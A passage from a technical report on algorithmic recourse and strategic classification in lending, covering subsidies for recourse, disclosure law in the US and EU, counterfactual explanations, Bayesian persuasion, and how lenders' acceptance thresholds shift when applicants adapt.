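All of these theorems hold the set of public profiles fixed, so they describe how applicants respond to a subsidy before the provider reconsiders whom to tell. Social cost also falls partly because the measure leaves out the subsidy itself. If improvement costs 0.8 and the subsidy is 50%, the measure includes the 0.4 the applicant pays but not the 0.4 someone else pays.

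The gap in recourse rates between groups is guaranteed to shrink only if the subsidy is large enough. Suppose improvement costs 1.2 for members of a better-off group and 2 for members of another, and nobody has a profile worth copying. Without a subsidy, nobody improves and there is no gap. A 25% subsidy lowers the costs to 0.9 and 1.5, so everyone in the better-off group improves and nobody in the other group does. A 60% subsidy lowers them to 0.48 and 0.8, and both groups improve. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, too, small subsidies can widen the gap and large ones narrow it.

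It is hard to tell how large the subsidy needs to be, because the paper labels subsidies inconsistently. The captions describe the number on each curve as the reduction in cost, and the appendix treats 0 as no subsidy. But the discussion of the results describes values of 0.4 or less as "strong" and values of 0.6 or more as "less strong", which makes sense only if the number is the share the applicant still pays. A curve labelled 0.4 could therefore represent either a 40% or a 60% subsidy.

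The subsidy would come from a third party, such as a government or a financial institution. Chen and colleagues cite an American small-business programme that combines microloans with training. They leave open whether the benefits would justify the expense. They also warn that a provider in control of the subsidy would put its own utility first.

*Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification* (2023) considers an alternative in which the provider gives everyone the best available recourse and uses audits to discourage misreporting. Chen and colleagues prefer subsidies because audits usually depend on large fines, and a mistaken audit would punish someone who told the truth.

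### When the provider can raise the bar

A subsidy can also change the rule that applicants face. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies a provider that pays part of a disadvantaged group's costs and can then choose a new acceptance threshold. The model belongs to strategic classification, so the provider is subsidising manipulation, which does not make applicants more qualified.

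In the paper's example, applicants have a score between 0 and 1, and acceptance is worth 1. Members of group A are qualified from 0.4 upwards and members of group B from 0.3, but group A can inflate its scores more cheaply. The provider must use the same threshold for both groups. Without a subsidy it chooses 0.398, which sorts group B perfectly but lets in some unqualified members of group A. A subsidy makes the two groups' costs more alike, so the provider can raise the threshold to exclude them while wrongly rejecting fewer members of group B than it would without the subsidy. The costs in the last row follow from the paper's formulas.

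| | No subsidy | Provider pays 44% of group B's costs |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance threshold | 0.398 | 0.546 |
| Wrongly accepted | Group A, scores from 0.272 to 0.4 | Nobody |
| Wrongly rejected | Nobody | Group B, scores from 0.3 to 0.348 |
| Cost to a group B applicant with a score of 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.99 |

The applicant in the last row pays about twice as much as before, even though the provider covers 44% of the cost. No applicant in either group gains and some in both groups lose, while the provider is better off. Hu and colleagues give two more such examples and note that subsidies don't always have this effect.

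This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' theorems, which keep the classifier fixed and assume that recourse improves people. A provider that earns money from each person who improves has less reason to make its classifier stricter. Still, in Olckers and Walsh's example, a subsidy led the provider to make fewer offers even though recourse did improve people.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a conscientious provider can avoid the harm by classifying people as it did before the subsidy. A government paying for recourse could make this a condition of the subsidy, but enforcing the condition would require access to the classifier, which is secret in Chen and colleagues' model.

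### What the law makes a provider disclose

American law leaves providers mostly free to withhold recourse. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. A reason such as "card debt too high" may satisfy this rule, and it does not give other applicants a complete profile to copy.

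The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, had issued guidance on how it applied to algorithms. Circular 2022-03 dealt with refusals based on complex algorithms. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB told lenders that use AI not to rely on its sample checklist of reasons when the list didn't contain the real ones. The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) counts 67 documents withdrawn that day and explains how lawyers can still use them in court. Lenders must still give specific reasons, because the statute and the regulation require them.

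The agency may since have restated its position. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, describes a "Circular 2026-03" of 5 May 2026, under which lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons even when their models are hard to interpret. Liput may have confused this with the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, which has a very similar number and subject.

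A more consequential change removes the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal effects even if the lender didn't intend them. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the rule removing it has been in force since 21 July 2026. If withholding recourse to prevent copying falls hardest on disadvantaged groups, as Chen and colleagues conclude, applicants now have a weaker basis for challenging it under Regulation B. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges the rule in federal court.

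European law comes closer to requiring recourse. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a customer refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles such a person to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. It said that a mathematical formula isn't enough, but that telling the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result could be.

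A lender that answers this way might write that €2,000 less debt would have led to approval. That is very nearly a recourse recommendation, and because everyone who asks is entitled to an explanation, the lender could no longer choose whom to tell. But the judgment allows other kinds of explanation, and a lender worried about copying would probably prefer one of those. An explanation based on different data could also cite a change the applicant can't make, and it wouldn't guarantee approval of the next application. A lender that claims a trade secret has to show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

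Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems, including those used for credit scoring, hiring and university admissions, significantly affects them. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It doesn't have to say what would change the outcome, so Article 86 limits withholding less than the court's ruling might. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the article applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the sections that classify and regulate high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but its scope depends on that classification, so it is debatable whether people could use the right during a postponement.

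A provider would resist a duty to tell everyone more strongly if more applicants would copy. With Ana, Ben and Cara, the duty lowers the provider's payoff only from 0.25 to 0.22. If Ben also preferred copying to improving, the provider would choose to tell nobody, and the duty would lower its payoff from 0 to −0.57. It would then have a strong reason to check applications more thoroughly or to stop using features that are easy to fake.

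## Choosing what to reveal

A provider that worries about copying chooses whom to tell, and any provider can choose what to tell them. A rejected borrower could often qualify in several ways, and the lender may recommend one that takes more effort because it makes the borrower safer to lend to. A lender with a secret rule can even recommend changes that won't affect its decision.

### A limited set of explanations

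*Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2020) describes a provider that picks a small set of acceptable profiles and shows one of them to each applicant it rejects. Computer scientists call the profile shown a *counterfactual explanation* because it describes a different version of the applicant whom the provider would have accepted. In this model it is also an offer of recourse, because the provider guarantees acceptance to anyone who reaches the profile.

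Applicants value acceptance at 1, so they follow an explanation if doing so costs them at most 1. They know nothing about the rule except their own explanation. The provider earns each accepted person's probability of repaying minus a break-even probability. It chooses its explanations knowing how applicants will respond, so the outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium.

The standard recourse problem is to find the lowest-cost route to acceptance. This provider instead shows each applicant the profile with the highest probability of repayment among those the applicant would be willing to reach. Someone who could qualify at a cost of 0.2 may see only a profile that costs 0.9. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez argue that the bigger improvement is likely to serve the applicant better in the long run. That may well be true of paying down debt, but the applicant's payoff in the model doesn't include long-run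 benefits.

The provider limits itself to k explanations because an outsider could otherwise work out its rule by posing as many different applicants. Finding the best k is NP-hard even when the rule is fixed. The proof uses Set Cover, an NP-hard problem that asks whether k sets from a collection can together contain every element. Each element becomes a group of rejected applicants, and each set becomes a profile that only the groups for that set's elements can reach. The proof assumes that everyone who reaches one of these profiles is certain to repay. The provider then earns the maximum only if every group can reach at least one of its k profiles, which requires k sets that together cover all the elements. A fast method for choosing the best explanations would therefore also solve Set Cover quickly.

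If the rule is fixed, the provider can get at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the maximum payoff by repeatedly adding the explanation that increases its payoff most. This holds because the payoff is submodular and an extra explanation never lowers it.

### When the rule can change too

The provider can do better still by choosing its rule and its explanations together. For any set of explanations, the best rule is easy to find. The provider must accept every profile it shows to applicants. Nobody will move to any other profile, so the decision about each of those affects only the people who start there, and the provider can make each decision separately with at most k comparisons.

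The provider rejects people below the break-even probability of repaying. It accepts people above it, unless one of its explanations describes a safer profile they would be willing to work towards. In that case it rejects them so that they make the change. Accepting them some of the time would weaken their incentive to change, so the best rule involves no randomness. The rule also has no single threshold. The provider may reject someone with a 90% probability of repaying and accept someone with 86%, because only the first person can feasibly improve.

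The paper's smallest example has three groups of applicants. One tenth are certain to repay, eight tenths repay with probability 0.5, and one tenth repay with probability 0.4. The break-even probability is 0.1, so all three groups are profitable. Reaching the safest profile costs the middle group 0.3 and the riskiest group 0.4. The first row and the last column below follow from the paper's formulas.

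| Profiles the provider shows | Whom it accepts as they are | Provider's payoff | Applicants' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everyone | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Safest | Safest group | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Safest and middle | Safest and middle groups | 0.50 | 0.96 |

Adding the middle profile lowers the provider's payoff from 0.90 to 0.50, because the provider must then accept the large group that already has it. The payoff is still submodular, but adding explanations no longer always raises it. The paper therefore uses a randomised version of the step-by-step method, which guarantees only about 37% of the maximum payoff.

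Compared with showing nothing, the provider doubles its payoff by initially refusing 90% of the applicants, all of whom it would otherwise have accepted. Olckers and Walsh found this harm among applicants just above the old cutoff. Here it can affect any profitable applicant who could feasibly become safer.

### Results on loan and credit card data

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez tested both methods on about 1.27 million LendingClub loans and 30,000 credit card holders. They grouped people into 400 profiles in the first dataset and 3,200 in the second, and set the break-even probability so that an ordinary threshold rule would accept half of them. In the main comparison the provider could use 20 explanations for the loans and 160 for the credit cards.

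Both methods earned the provider more than giving no explanations or giving lowest-cost ones. Choosing the decision rule along with the explanations brought the largest gains, especially when features were easy to change. In the credit card data, most people did not improve when only the explanations were better, partly because people can't change their age or erase a late payment. A large share did improve when the provider also adjusted its rule.

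One cardholder, an unmarried student under 25, had a 16% risk of default. The lowest-cost advice was to cut the monthly bill by about $150 and limit high spending to two months in six, which would lower the risk to 13%. The provider's preferred advice was to cut the bill by about $400 and limit high spending to one month in six, which would lower the risk to 11%. Under the model, the student would have followed either recommendation.

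In another test, applicants sometimes saw a second explanation and followed whichever suited them better. The provider kept most of its advantage even when such leaks were common. This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues, because in this model the probability of repaying depends only on the profile, so applicants can't fake an improvement and everyone who follows a leaked explanation really improves. The LendingClub data also cover only approved loans, so the "rejected" half actually received loans.

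The choice of explanations affected age groups differently. With 32 explanations to hand out, the provider concentrated on cardholders aged 25 to 59 and ignored the potential of those over 60 to improve. A quota of explanations for each age group spread the improvements more evenly across them.

### Recommendations from a secret rule

*Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (Harris et al., 2021) considers a provider that recommends an action without promising acceptance. Applicants don't know the decision rule, and the people who advise them can't change it. In a bank, for example, one department may set the credit threshold while another advises applicants.

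The model is a case of *Bayesian persuasion*, a framework that the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. A sender who will learn something that the receiver doesn't know commits in advance to a scheme for turning that information into messages. The receiver knows the scheme, sees the message, updates their beliefs and acts. Applied to recourse, it works like this:

1. The provider and the applicant start with the same beliefs about what the rule will be.
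2. The provider announces a scheme, which gives the probability of each recommendation under each possible rule.
3. The provider trains its classifier and learns the actual rule.
4. It makes a recommendation according to the scheme.
5. The applicant decides what to do, and the provider applies the rule.

A scheme is *Bayesian incentive-compatible* if following its recommendation is always a best response. For every action a that the scheme might recommend and every alternative a′, this requires

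E[u(a, θ) | the provider recommends a] ≥ E[u(a′, θ) | the provider recommends a],

where θ is the hidden rule and u is the applicant's payoff.

The paper's simplest example has one action, paying off debt, and a hidden threshold for the credit score. The numbers here are illustrative. Acceptance is worth +1 to the applicant, rejection is worth −1, and paying off the debt costs 0.8. The lender gets 1 if the applicant pays off the debt and 0 otherwise, whether or not it grants the loan.

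| Where the threshold lies | Probability | Payoff from doing nothing | Payoff from paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of reach even after paying | 0.4 | −1 | −1.8 |
| Within reach by paying | 0.2 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Already met | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 |

Paying gains the applicant 2 if it changes the decision, so it is worth the cost of 0.8 only if the chance of a change is at least 40%. Without further information the chance is 20%, so the applicant does nothing.

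The lender can raise it to exactly 40%. Its scheme always recommends paying when the threshold is within reach, and recommends it with probability q in the other two cases. The highest q that applicants will put up with is

q = π(2 − c) / (c(1 − π)) = (0.2 × 1.2) / (0.8 × 0.8) = 0.375,

where π is the probability that the threshold is within reach and c is the cost of paying. (If the formula gives more than 1, q is 1.) The lender then recommends paying half the time, and the applicant goes along with it.

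| What the lender reveals | Probability that the applicant pays | Applicant's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −0.20 |
| A recommendation | 0.5 | −0.20 |
| The threshold | 0.2 | 0.04 |

An applicant who follows the recommendation has a 40% chance of changing the decision. There is a 30% chance that the lender would have accepted them anyway, and a 30% chance that it still rejects them. So the recommendation may not be recourse in the usual sense. In Harris and colleagues' model, applicants act before they get a decision. Someone whom the lender had already rejected could rule out that they already qualified, but the lender could still mix useful recommendations with ones that wouldn't get them accepted.

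### Who gains from persuasion

Harris and colleagues show that the best scheme is always at least as good for the provider as revealing everything or nothing. The gap can be close to the maximum possible. For example, if paying costs 0.2 and has a 9% chance of changing the decision, the applicant pays with probability 0.9 under the best scheme, 0.09 if the lender reveals the threshold, and 0 if it reveals nothing.

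The paper also states that persuasion never leaves the applicant worse off in expectation. This is true compared with no disclosure, since the applicant can always ignore the advice. Compared with full disclosure, however, the applicant in the example loses 0.24, the expected cost of paying off debt when doing so doesn't affect the decision. The applicant gains nothing from the recommendations because the lender adds useless ones until following them is barely worthwhile.

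With more features and actions, the provider can find its best scheme by linear programming. To do this, the provider groups rules that would give the applicant the same reasons to act. The number of groups can grow exponentially with the number of features, so the paper also gives a faster method that samples possible rules and finds a nearly optimal scheme.

They simulated the approach with data on 9,282 home-equity borrowers, using four features of each borrower and invented costs for changing those features. In every setting, the best scheme gave the provider a payoff at least as high as either alternative did, and its average advantage grew as applicants became less certain about the rule. They measured only the provider's payoff.

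### If applicants cannot check

The lender's advantage depends on applicants believing that it follows its scheme. Harris and colleagues say that the lender can commit to the scheme because it announces it before training the classifier. But once the lender has trained the classifier and knows the threshold, it gains by recommending payment every time, and an applicant who sees a single recommendation can't tell whether q was 0.375 or 1.

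Suppose applicants expect this. If any message led them to act, the lender would always send it, so it would carry no information. Applicants therefore do nothing, and the lender's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0. Revealing the threshold in a way applicants could verify would have earned the lender 0.2.

Applicants might instead monitor how often the lender makes each recommendation. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, study receivers who can see the overall frequency of each message, as employers can see a university's grade distribution. They call a scheme credible if the sender can't gain by swapping messages while keeping each message's frequency the same. Every scheme is credible if the sender cares only about what the receiver does, as the lender in the example does.

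The test is harder to use for recourse because everyone faces the same rule. The lender's 50% is an average over all the rules it might have trained. Once it has a particular rule, applicants with the same credit score would receive the recommendation either 100% or 37.5% of the time, depending on the rule. If they saw the published frequency, they could tell whether paying could help, and they would stop following the useless recommendations.

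Persuasion can also fail if the sender cares who follows its advice. In Lin and Liu's used-car example, a dealer promises to pass all the good cars and some of the bad ones. But the dealer would rather keep the good cars, and can secretly fail them and pass an equal number of bad ones in their place. Buyers expect this and buy nothing. A lender would face a similar temptation if it gained most when people it would accept anyway became safer borrowers.

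### Proving facts about the rule

Commitment matters less if the lender can prove facts about its rule. Suppose it replaces the random choice with a fixed list of thresholds, containing every threshold the applicant can reach and enough others to bring the total probability to 0.5. When the actual threshold is on the list, the lender proves this without revealing which one it is; otherwise no such proof exists. An applicant who sees the proof has the same 40% chance of changing the decision as before.

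*Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) proves that this works generally when the receiver chooses between two actions and there are enough possible situations. It is only one possible equilibrium, and it requires applicants to treat silence as bad news. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) finds that the persuasion outcome can still occur when the sender sometimes has no evidence to show, if this is rare enough.

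Software for such proofs is becoming practical. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a bank first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, which keeps the model secret but exposes any later change to it. The bank then attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each explanation, which shows, without revealing the model, that the bank used that model and followed the stated method. In tests on neural networks, a proof took at most 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check.

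The system covers LIME, a standard explanation method that approximates the model near one person with a simple linear formula. The system would need further work to handle recommendations, but it already generates random numbers that neither the bank nor the customer can rig, which a scheme like the lender's would require. A proof of this kind shows that the bank kept to its method, but not that the method is good for applicants.

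### Honest explanations can still steer people

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) examines explanations between parties with opposing interests, such as a bank and a customer who suspects discrimination. For each person in the German Credit dataset, the paper reports more than 100 different counterfactual explanations and no principled way to choose among them. For a typical person, fewer than half of the explanations that worked for one common type of classifier also worked for another. A bank can therefore steer applicants, without lying, by choosing which explanation to give or which classifier to use.

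They conclude that such explanations are "either trivial or harmful" when interests conflict, and that an examiner who can query the classifier should ignore them and test its decisions directly. This seems too harsh for recourse. There may be no single right answer to which factor mattered most in a refusal, but it is possible to check whether a bank keeps a promise to approve anyone who reduces their debt by €2,000. An applicant can check only by reducing the debt, and even a bank that keeps its promise may be hiding an easier route to approval. An examiner with access to the classifier could check for both broken promises and hidden routes.

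*Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (Vo, Chau and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simple safeguard in which the provider attaches to each recommendation the true prediction that would result from following it. Applicants can then compare the benefit with their own cost of changing, so they never follow advice that leaves them worse off than doing nothing. In a simulation with 100 applicants, LIME led 95% to make changes that left them worse off. Another approximation method did this to 49%, and recommendations with a true prediction did it to none, even though the researchers generated those recommendations at random. The zero follows from the assumption that applicants either follow the advice or do nothing, and the other two figures come from one artificial prediction formula.

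In the lender's example, this safeguard would end useless recommendations. Applicants would make changes only when they could reach the threshold, and both sides would get the same outcomes as under full disclosure.

An explanation passes Vo and colleagues' test if following it is better for the applicant than staying rejected. The provider could still ask for more than necessary or change its rule to encourage effort. Every explanation in Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez's three-group example passes, yet applicants' average payoff falls from 1 to 0.72 when the provider shows only the safest profile. Vo and colleagues also find that the provider benefits from choosing its model and recommendations together. In their simulation with German Credit data, this raised the F1 score, a standard accuracy measure, to 0.90, compared with 0.84 to 0.86 for fixed methods of choosing recommendations.

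### Hiding a rule that keeps changing

Secrecy can also hurt a provider that revises its rule repeatedly. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, compare a provider that publishes its current rule before each applicant arrives with one that hides it. In their model, the provider offers no recourse and only wants to minimize wrong decisions. Applicants who can't see the current rule respond to a weighted average of past rules, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one after it.

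In the worst case, hiding the rule multiplies the number of mistakes by roughly k × 1/(1 − γ), where k is the largest number of different starting profiles that applicants can make look the same. Shao and colleagues prove that each factor is unavoidable in some cases.

The first arises because applicants keep trying to satisfy old rules. Suppose a university used to reward a mathematics prize and now rewards a science prize. Good applicants who could have won either prize still enter the mathematics competition, and the university wrongly rejects them. If γ is 0.9, so that 1/(1 − γ) is 10, the new rule needs about seven rounds to outweigh a long history of the old one.

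When applicants have to guess which changes will get them accepted, it is harder for the provider to learn from its mistakes. Applicants who know that no available change will get them accepted have no reason to make one, so the provider sees their true features when it rejects them. Applicants who are guessing may change their features anyway, and if several kinds of applicant end up with the same profile, the provider can't tell which kind it has wrongly rejected.

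These are worst-case results for providers that don't randomise, and they assume that some rule available to the provider would make no mistakes if applicants knew it. Secrecy could still help in a typical case. The results also don't cover a provider that gives advice, as Harris and colleagues' does, and earns its payoff from applicants' effort instead of from accurate decisions.

In Shao and colleagues' model, applicants can also see every past rule, as they might if universities published their old cutoffs. If a bank has never published a rule, applicants have to learn from other people's results. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* studied that situation and, according to Harris and colleagues, found that small errors in applicants' estimates of the rule can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy.

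## Who moves first

A lender that keeps revising its rule is responding to its applicants, while one that announces a rule and sticks to it makes the applicants respond to the rule. This difference can change the acceptance threshold the lender ends up with, even when the applicants are the same.

### One lender and its possible thresholds

The following example is invented. Applicants' scores fall evenly between 0 and 1, and someone with a score of x repays with probability x. The lender gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 2 on a default, so accepting this person is worth

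x − 2(1 − x) = 3x − 2,

which is positive when x is above 2/3. If nobody changes their score, the lender sets its threshold at 2/3.

Now suppose each applicant gains 1 from being accepted and loses 0.05 for every 0.01 they add to their score. Applicants will raise their scores by up to 0.2 if that gets them accepted. Assume for now that this is pure manipulation. A threshold of t then lets in everyone with a true score of at least t − 0.2.

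A lender that commits first raises its threshold t to offset this. Solving t − 0.2 = 2/3 gives t ≈ 0.867, which is the threshold in the Stackelberg equilibrium.

If neither side commits, the lender takes the scores it sees as given and asks whether another threshold would serve it better. At a threshold of t, it faces three groups:

- People with true scores above t have changed nothing. They are profitable if t is at least 2/3.
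- People with true scores between t − 0.2 and t all show a score of exactly t. Their average true score is t − 0.1, and the lender can't tell them apart. It is willing to accept them only if t − 0.1 is at least 2/3, which means t must be at least 0.767.
- People with true scores below t − 0.2 have given up and show their true scores. The lender is willing to reject them all only if t − 0.2 is at most 2/3, which means t can't exceed 0.867.

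Any threshold from about 0.767 to 0.867 is therefore a Nash equilibrium. The payoffs below are averages over all applicants, including those rejected.

| | Threshold | Lowest true score accepted | Lender's payoff | Applicants' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody adapts | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Only applicants adapt | 0.667 | 0.467 | 0.107 | 0.433 |
| Lowest Nash threshold | 0.767 | 0.567 | 0.152 | 0.333 |
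| Lender commits first | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.233 |

The lender makes the same loans in the top and bottom rows, but in the bottom row three in five successful applicants have to inflate a score that was already good enough.

In each of the last three rows, applicants spend an average of 0.1 on manipulation, but who spends it depends on the threshold. At 0.667, it is people the lender would rather refuse, and at 0.867, it is people the lender wants to accept.

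The lender also has no incentive to abandon the threshold of 0.867 once applicants have adapted, because that threshold is itself a Nash equilibrium. Committing to it only determines which of the possible equilibria occurs. Olckers and Walsh's provider has more trouble keeping its commitment, because it can be tempted to accept people who ignored its offer of recourse.

### What deserving applicants pay

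Milli and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. When costs are continuous and applicants of every quality exist, the Nash thresholds form an interval that starts at or above the threshold for a population that doesn't adapt and ends at the Stackelberg threshold. Their provider maximises accuracy, so it starts from a 50% chance of repayment instead of 2/3, but they check the same three groups in the proof.

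Milli and colleagues measure the cost to applicants as *social burden*, the average recourse cost of people who would repay. In the lending example, the social burden at threshold t is 5t³/3, which gives 0.49 at 0.667, 0.75 at 0.767 and 1.08 at 0.867. It can exceed 1, the value of acceptance, because it includes people for whom reaching the threshold isn't worthwhile. They show that a provider can't improve on its accuracy at the non-strategic threshold without increasing this burden.

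The increase can also be larger for some groups than for others. In a sample of 301,536 credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. With an assumed cost for each point gained, the gap in burden between the two groups widened as the threshold rose, and it widened faster if that cost was also higher for Black borrowers.

Milli and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer Nash equilibria, which let the provider choose a lower burden. But a lender that can commit earns most at a threshold of 0.867 and has no reason of its own to set a lower one. It would do so only under outside pressure, or if its method of setting thresholds happened to stop at a lower value.

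### Retraining and anticipating

Retraining on recent data is one such way. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study models that change the population they make predictions about. Write D(θ) for the population that results when the provider uses rule θ. They distinguish two goals:

- A rule is *performatively optimal* if no other rule would do better on the population that the other rule would itself produce.
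- A rule is *performatively stable* if no other rule would do better on the population that the current rule has produced.

A provider that anticipates how applicants will respond looks for an optimal rule, which in strategic classification is the Stackelberg equilibrium. If a provider instead repeatedly fits the best rule to its latest data, it can stop only at a stable rule. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* matches stable rules to Nash equilibria. In the lending example, every threshold from 0.767 to 0.867 is stable, and 0.867 is also optimal.

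Suppose the lender starts with a threshold of 0.67 and can change it in steps of 0.01. After applicants adapt, only 57% of those scoring exactly 0.67 repay, while lending to everyone above that score is profitable. The lender raises the threshold to 0.68, applicants adapt again, and 58% of those scoring exactly 0.68 repay. After ten revisions the threshold is 0.77, where 67% of the applicants at the threshold repay, and the lender has no reason to raise it further. Retraining has brought the lender to the bottom of the stable range, to within rounding.

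If the lender instead starts too high, at 0.95, people with true scores between 0.667 and 0.75 would be profitable but can't reach the threshold. A lender that learns only from the loans it makes never sees how they would have repaid, so it may stay at 0.95. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies providers with this kind of partial data and notes that they would learn more if their acceptances were partly random. It aims for stability because finding the optimum usually requires trying several rules.

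Retraining doesn't always lead to a stable rule. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the provider's loss function is well behaved and the population reacts only weakly to changes in the rule. They also give an example in which the retrained model switches back and forth forever, because an event happens exactly when the model predicts that it's unlikely. A forecast of a traffic jam that keeps drivers at home would work like this. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* proves that once reactions are too strong for the convergence guarantee to hold, even an approximately stable rule can be as hard to find as a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem for which no fast method is known.

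A stable rule can also be far from optimal for the provider, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) show in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. Frankel and Kartik (2019) explain one reason in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. In their model, the provider sets an amount for each person, such as a credit limit, that rises with the person's score, and some people can inflate their scores more easily than others. The more the amount depends on the score, the more people inflate their scores, and the less the scores reveal about them.

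They illustrate this with possible values for the weight on the score, which is how strongly the amount depends on it. A provider that ignores manipulation uses a weight of 1, and repeated re-estimation brings it down to 0.7. A provider that commits does better with 0.6. Manipulation is lower at 0.6, so re-estimating from fresh data would give a weight of perhaps 0.75. The provider has to resist using that weight, so it needs real commitment, unlike the lender at 0.867.

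*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) describes a field test of a rule that anticipates manipulation. In Kenya, 1,557 people used an app, modelled on phone-based lending, that paid them cash according to how they used their phones. Frankel and Kartik cite the experiment as evidence that such a rule is valuable in practice.

They also interpret the 0.7 as the outcome of a competitive market, since a bank that used too little credit data would lose out to its rivals. Competition over the threshold in the lending example needs a separate analysis.

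Anticipating the response may help the provider without helping anyone else. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes *learning* about a population from *steering* it. Perdomo and colleagues mention a bank that charges a high interest rate to someone it considers risky, which makes a default more likely. If the bank were judged only on its predictions, that default would count as a success.

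### The slower side leads

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that whether the lender commits depends on how fast each side adapts. This report has so far treated commitment as the lender's choice.

If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers can study it and write messages that get through, so the filter's owner leads and the spammers follow. If the owner instead retrains the filter every few hours and the spammers change their messages once a week, a message that beats today's filter will soon fail. The spammers then do better to choose messages that will still get through after the owner retrains the filter in response, which makes the spammers the leaders.

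The side that updates faster generally has time to reach its best response before the slower side moves again. The slower side learns to expect this and chooses accordingly. Zrnic and colleagues prove that under suitable conditions, play approaches the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the slower side leads. A provider with enough data and computing power can therefore decide whether to lead or follow by setting how often it updates.

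A slow player leads only if it also anticipates how others will respond. In Shao and colleagues' model, the applicants who respond to an average of past rules are slow but don't anticipate anything, so they don't lead.

If one side's gain is always the other's loss, neither side does worse by following than by leading, because the follower sees the other's move before choosing its own. Lending isn't like that, and Zrnic and colleagues give an example from linear regression in which both sides prefer the applicants to lead. Each applicant can shift their features by up to B to get a higher prediction, and the provider wants accurate predictions. The figures below follow from the paper's formulas for B = 2, with the strength of the true relationship set to 1.

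| | Size of the shift | Provider's avoidable loss | Applicants' gain in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider leads | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Applicants lead | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

When the provider leads, it expects applicants to shift as far as they can, so it gives their features little weight. When applicants lead, they shift less because they know a larger shift would make the provider trust the features less. If B is 1 or less, the order makes no difference.

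The result relies on a prediction formula with no constant term. Everyone shifts by the same amount, so a provider that could add a constant would subtract the shift. Zrnic and colleagues also prove that neither side is worse off when applicants lead in a logistic regression model where only unqualified applicants manipulate, so not everyone shifts.

In the lending example, the lender can't gain by following. With a threshold of 0.867, it already earns 0.167, the most it could earn if it knew every true score. But applicants could gain by leading. Suppose only people with true scores between 0.617 and 0.717 inflated them, all to 0.717. Their average true score would be 2/3, so the lender would be barely willing to accept them. Applicants would get 0.358 on average and the lender 0.163, both more than at the lowest Nash threshold.

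To do this, applicants would have to act together. People with true scores between 0.517 and 0.617 could also reach 0.717, and if they did, the lender would refuse everyone at that score. Zrnic and colleagues treat the population as a single player. That fits their example of ride-hailing drivers who went offline together to trigger surge pricing and then came back for the higher fares, but borrowers who don't know one another have no obvious way to coordinate.

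Fast updating does not help institutions in every model. In *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025), those that readapt faster are more likely to end up with the outcome they like least.

Offering recourse limits how quickly a provider can change its terms. Someone who joins Path to Apple Card may need four months to complete it, so its terms have to last at least that long. A provider that keeps its promise of recourse acts as a leader, at least towards the people who received the offer.

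### If applicants really improve

The calculations change if raising a score also raises the chance of repaying. In the extreme case, someone who raises their score to t repays with probability t.

A lender that commits first now has a different reason to be strict. Raising the threshold t slightly makes everyone who improves just enough to meet it a safer borrower. These people make up 0.2 of the population, so the gain is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 per unit of threshold. Raising the threshold also makes the people at the bottom of this group give up, and each of them would have been worth 3t − 2 after improving. The two effects balance when 3t − 2 = 0.6, which again gives a threshold of 0.867.

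A lender that only retrains, by contrast, has no reason to raise the threshold from 2/3, because the people who have just reached it repay two thirds of the time and the lender breaks even on them. Nash thresholds now range from 0.667 to 0.867.

| | Threshold | Lender's payoff | Applicants' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, lender retrains | 0.767 | 0.152 | 0.333 |
| Manipulation, lender commits | 0.867 | 0.167 | 0.233 |
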